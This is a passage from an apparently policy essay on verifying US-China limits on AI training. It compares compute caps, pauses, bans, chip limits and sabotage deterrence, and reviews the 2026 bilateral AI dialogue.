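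Inspectors could search for hidden sites with some confidence only if the cap were about 10^26 FLOP or higher. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at that cap would, after three years, match a run of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today, which is more than five times the figure Epoch AI has listed for Grok 4. A cap that inspectors can police at first may therefore allow, within a few years, the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

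### Lowering the cap, limiting chips or restricting research

Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improve, much as a limit on Iran's centrifuges has to fall as the machines improve to keep the country's breakout time the same. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their FLOP thresholds after the agreement took effect, under a council led by the United States and China. But either government could refuse a reduction that hurt its own companies. Agreeing in advance that the cap falls every year unless both governments vote to keep it would help by making delay less attractive. Inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller runs. If methods became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years.

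A limit on the total number of chips would address Gan's problem more directly. If computing power stopped growing, a secret programme that started in the second year would have no more chips than one that started on the first day, so the response window would no longer shrink for that reason. The limit would also restrict how many copies of a model could work on AI research and how long each could run. Aarne and Petrie think supply-chain tracking could verify such a limit without special hardware in the chips. The main drawback is that hospitals, banks and other ordinary users would compete for a fixed supply, even though the agreement is meant to restrain training. The limit also would not stop better methods from making each chip more useful.

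Restricting research deals with those methods. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans on work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Such a ban could do more than any hardware rule to slow the erosion of a FLOP cap, but it would be the hardest of the three to check. A researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips, and the same idea may make a lawful model cheaper to run. Discoveries would also go unpublished, so a government might not know how far its rival's methods had advanced. Plan A's public research would avoid that problem but speed up the improvements that make a limit out of date.

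None of these remedies is enough alone. The most promising approach is probably to combine a limit on new chips with a training cap that falls on a schedule, because chip factories are easier to monitor than research and a schedule avoids a new negotiation each year. Research restrictions could then cover a short list of especially dangerous projects instead of the whole field.

### A cap, a pause and a ban compared

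A pause here means both countries stop training more capable models for a fixed period but keep using existing ones. A ban means nobody trains AI models of any size.

| | Cap of about 10^26 FLOP | Pause in frontier training | Ban on all AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cheating | Lowest at first, because rivals still train large models | Higher, especially if chips accumulate | Highest if rivals have dismissed their training teams |
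| Ease of detection | Forbidden runs look like lawful ones but are large | Smaller runs may be enough to cheat, and lawful use hides them | Any training is a violation, but lawful use still hides it unless the chips are off |
| Breakout time | Short, because chips and staff are ready | Short, and shorter each year if chips accumulate | Short if the chips remain, long if they are gone |
| Willingness to join | Highest | Depends on fear of a race and on the end date | Lowest |

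Breakout time depends more on how many chips governments keep than on which of these agreements they choose. A country with a million H100s could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. It could do this under a cap, a pause or a ban, provided it still had the chips and the people who know how to use them. It would gain little from an open breakout if the other country could do the same within days. Under a ban, a government with a hidden stock of chips would have much longer to exploit it if its rivals had scrapped theirs. A ban would therefore resemble nuclear disarmament in both its advantages and its dangers.

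Violations of a training ban would be easier to detect than violations of a cap only if the ban also stopped ordinary use of AI. If the ban left chips running, a cap at 10^26 FLOP could be easier to verify, since inspectors would look for one very large training run instead of thousands of possible small ones.

A country gains little by cheating in the final months of a pause. If its secret programme needs six months to overtake the other country and the pause ends in four, the other country will restart before the cheater can finish. The danger comes afterwards. In Gan's scenario, racing at full speed has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 24-month mutual pause cuts this to 7 percent. That assumes the first country to reach the most advanced level somehow makes the other's programme harmless. If the second programme runs to completion anyway, the risk after the same pause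 is 79 percent. These probabilities come from an invented scenario, but they show how much the value of a pause depends on what follows it.

Willingness to join may matter more than the other tests, because an agreement that only one of the two countries signs restrains only that country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect that even if both countries paused, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covered it too.

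The leading country would also prefer a narrower promise. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might offer not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, for example by forgoing advanced missile defences, while it continued to develop AI. Its rival would have reason to refuse, because by the time somebody invented a threatening technology the agreement had not foreseen, the leader would be too far ahead for the rival to bargain effectively. The rival would do better to demand equal limits early, while it still had military and economic power to bargain with.

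On these tests, a high cap is the easiest agreement to start and the least dangerous if it fails, but it may allow dangerous models. A pause addresses those models but carries a higher risk of secret cheating. A ban is worth that risk only to governments that believe, roughly as MIRI does, that even modest training runs are dangerous.

### Threatening sabotage

A country could also respond to a violation by disabling the violator's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

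In Gan's example, a violator who gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0 to it. If sabotage reduced that to zero, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 22 percent. But if the violator expected sabotage to follow only half of detections and otherwise kept its gain, the chance needed would rise to 44 percent. A government might hesitate more over sabotage than over restarting the race, because sabotage risks war with a nuclear power. Sabotage also works only if the attacker knows where the chips are and acts before the violator copies the finished model elsewhere. A country that expected such attacks would have good reason to scatter its data centres and keep foreign inspectors out, as Iran argued after its nuclear sites were bombed.

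Aarne and Petrie mention a less violent version, in which each bloc's chips need a licence that the other bloc can refuse to renew. Either bloc could then stop much of the other's computing without an attack. But a bloc that had secretly broken the licence lock on its own chips could switch off its rival's chips and continue alone. Licences are therefore safest when neither bloc can disable all of the other's chips at once, though this also makes them a weaker threat.

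### Doubts about Chinese and American compliance

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, that the problem is China's government more than the terms of an agreement. They say American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not obey. They also think Beijing favours limits because it is behind and wants the United States to slow down. They want the United States to advance as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing.

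An agreement with the same inspections on both sides could give China better information about the United States than the United States had about China, because their legal systems differ. If an American company cheated, its employees could go to journalists, courts or Congress, so China might learn of it without any inspectors. Chinese employees would run much greater risks if they reported cheating. This imbalance is a serious concern, and a reason to demand more access in China or to rely more on tracking AI chips.

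Dodge and Hochberg offer weaker support for their claim that Beijing has already decided to cheat. They cite its record on trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles treaty, and Soviet violations during the Cold War. These cases show that governments cheat when they expect little punishment, but the Soviet Union also dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar once it wanted something in return. China might even comply because it wants to slow the leader, if an enforced tie is better for it than a race it expects to lose. It might still comply only until it had caught up. In Gan's model, there is much less time to respond when the two countries have equal computing power, so a limit on the growth of chips would matter most to an American government worried about this.

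They also argue that AI is too general a technology for inspections or ceilings. This is persuasive for limits on what people use AI to do, since one model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, but less so for a limit on chips, which their own alternative depends on controlling. They admit that current export controls let many chips through. Better tracking of chips would help either policy, and an agreement could also give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which export controls do not.

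Chinese officials could ask similar questions about the United States, which left the Iran agreement while inspectors still reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle it. A government with that view would be unlikely to sign a strict cap, and even if it did, its successor might not keep it.

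### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have announced no limit on training compute. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

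In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent said, before Trump's trip to China that month, that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there, but it is unclear whether the separate round of the dialogue due by November took place.

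Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither government can cite a definition of a military decision or of taking part in one, so inspectors would have nothing to verify.

The incident channel could help a later agreement on training. A government that found an unexplained gap in a data centre's records could ask about it before restarting its own training, and a quick answer might prevent a false alarm from ending the agreement. But a cheater could use the exchange to stall. The government asking would therefore need the right to send inspectors, with a deadline for their access shorter than the time the other side needed to finish a forbidden run.
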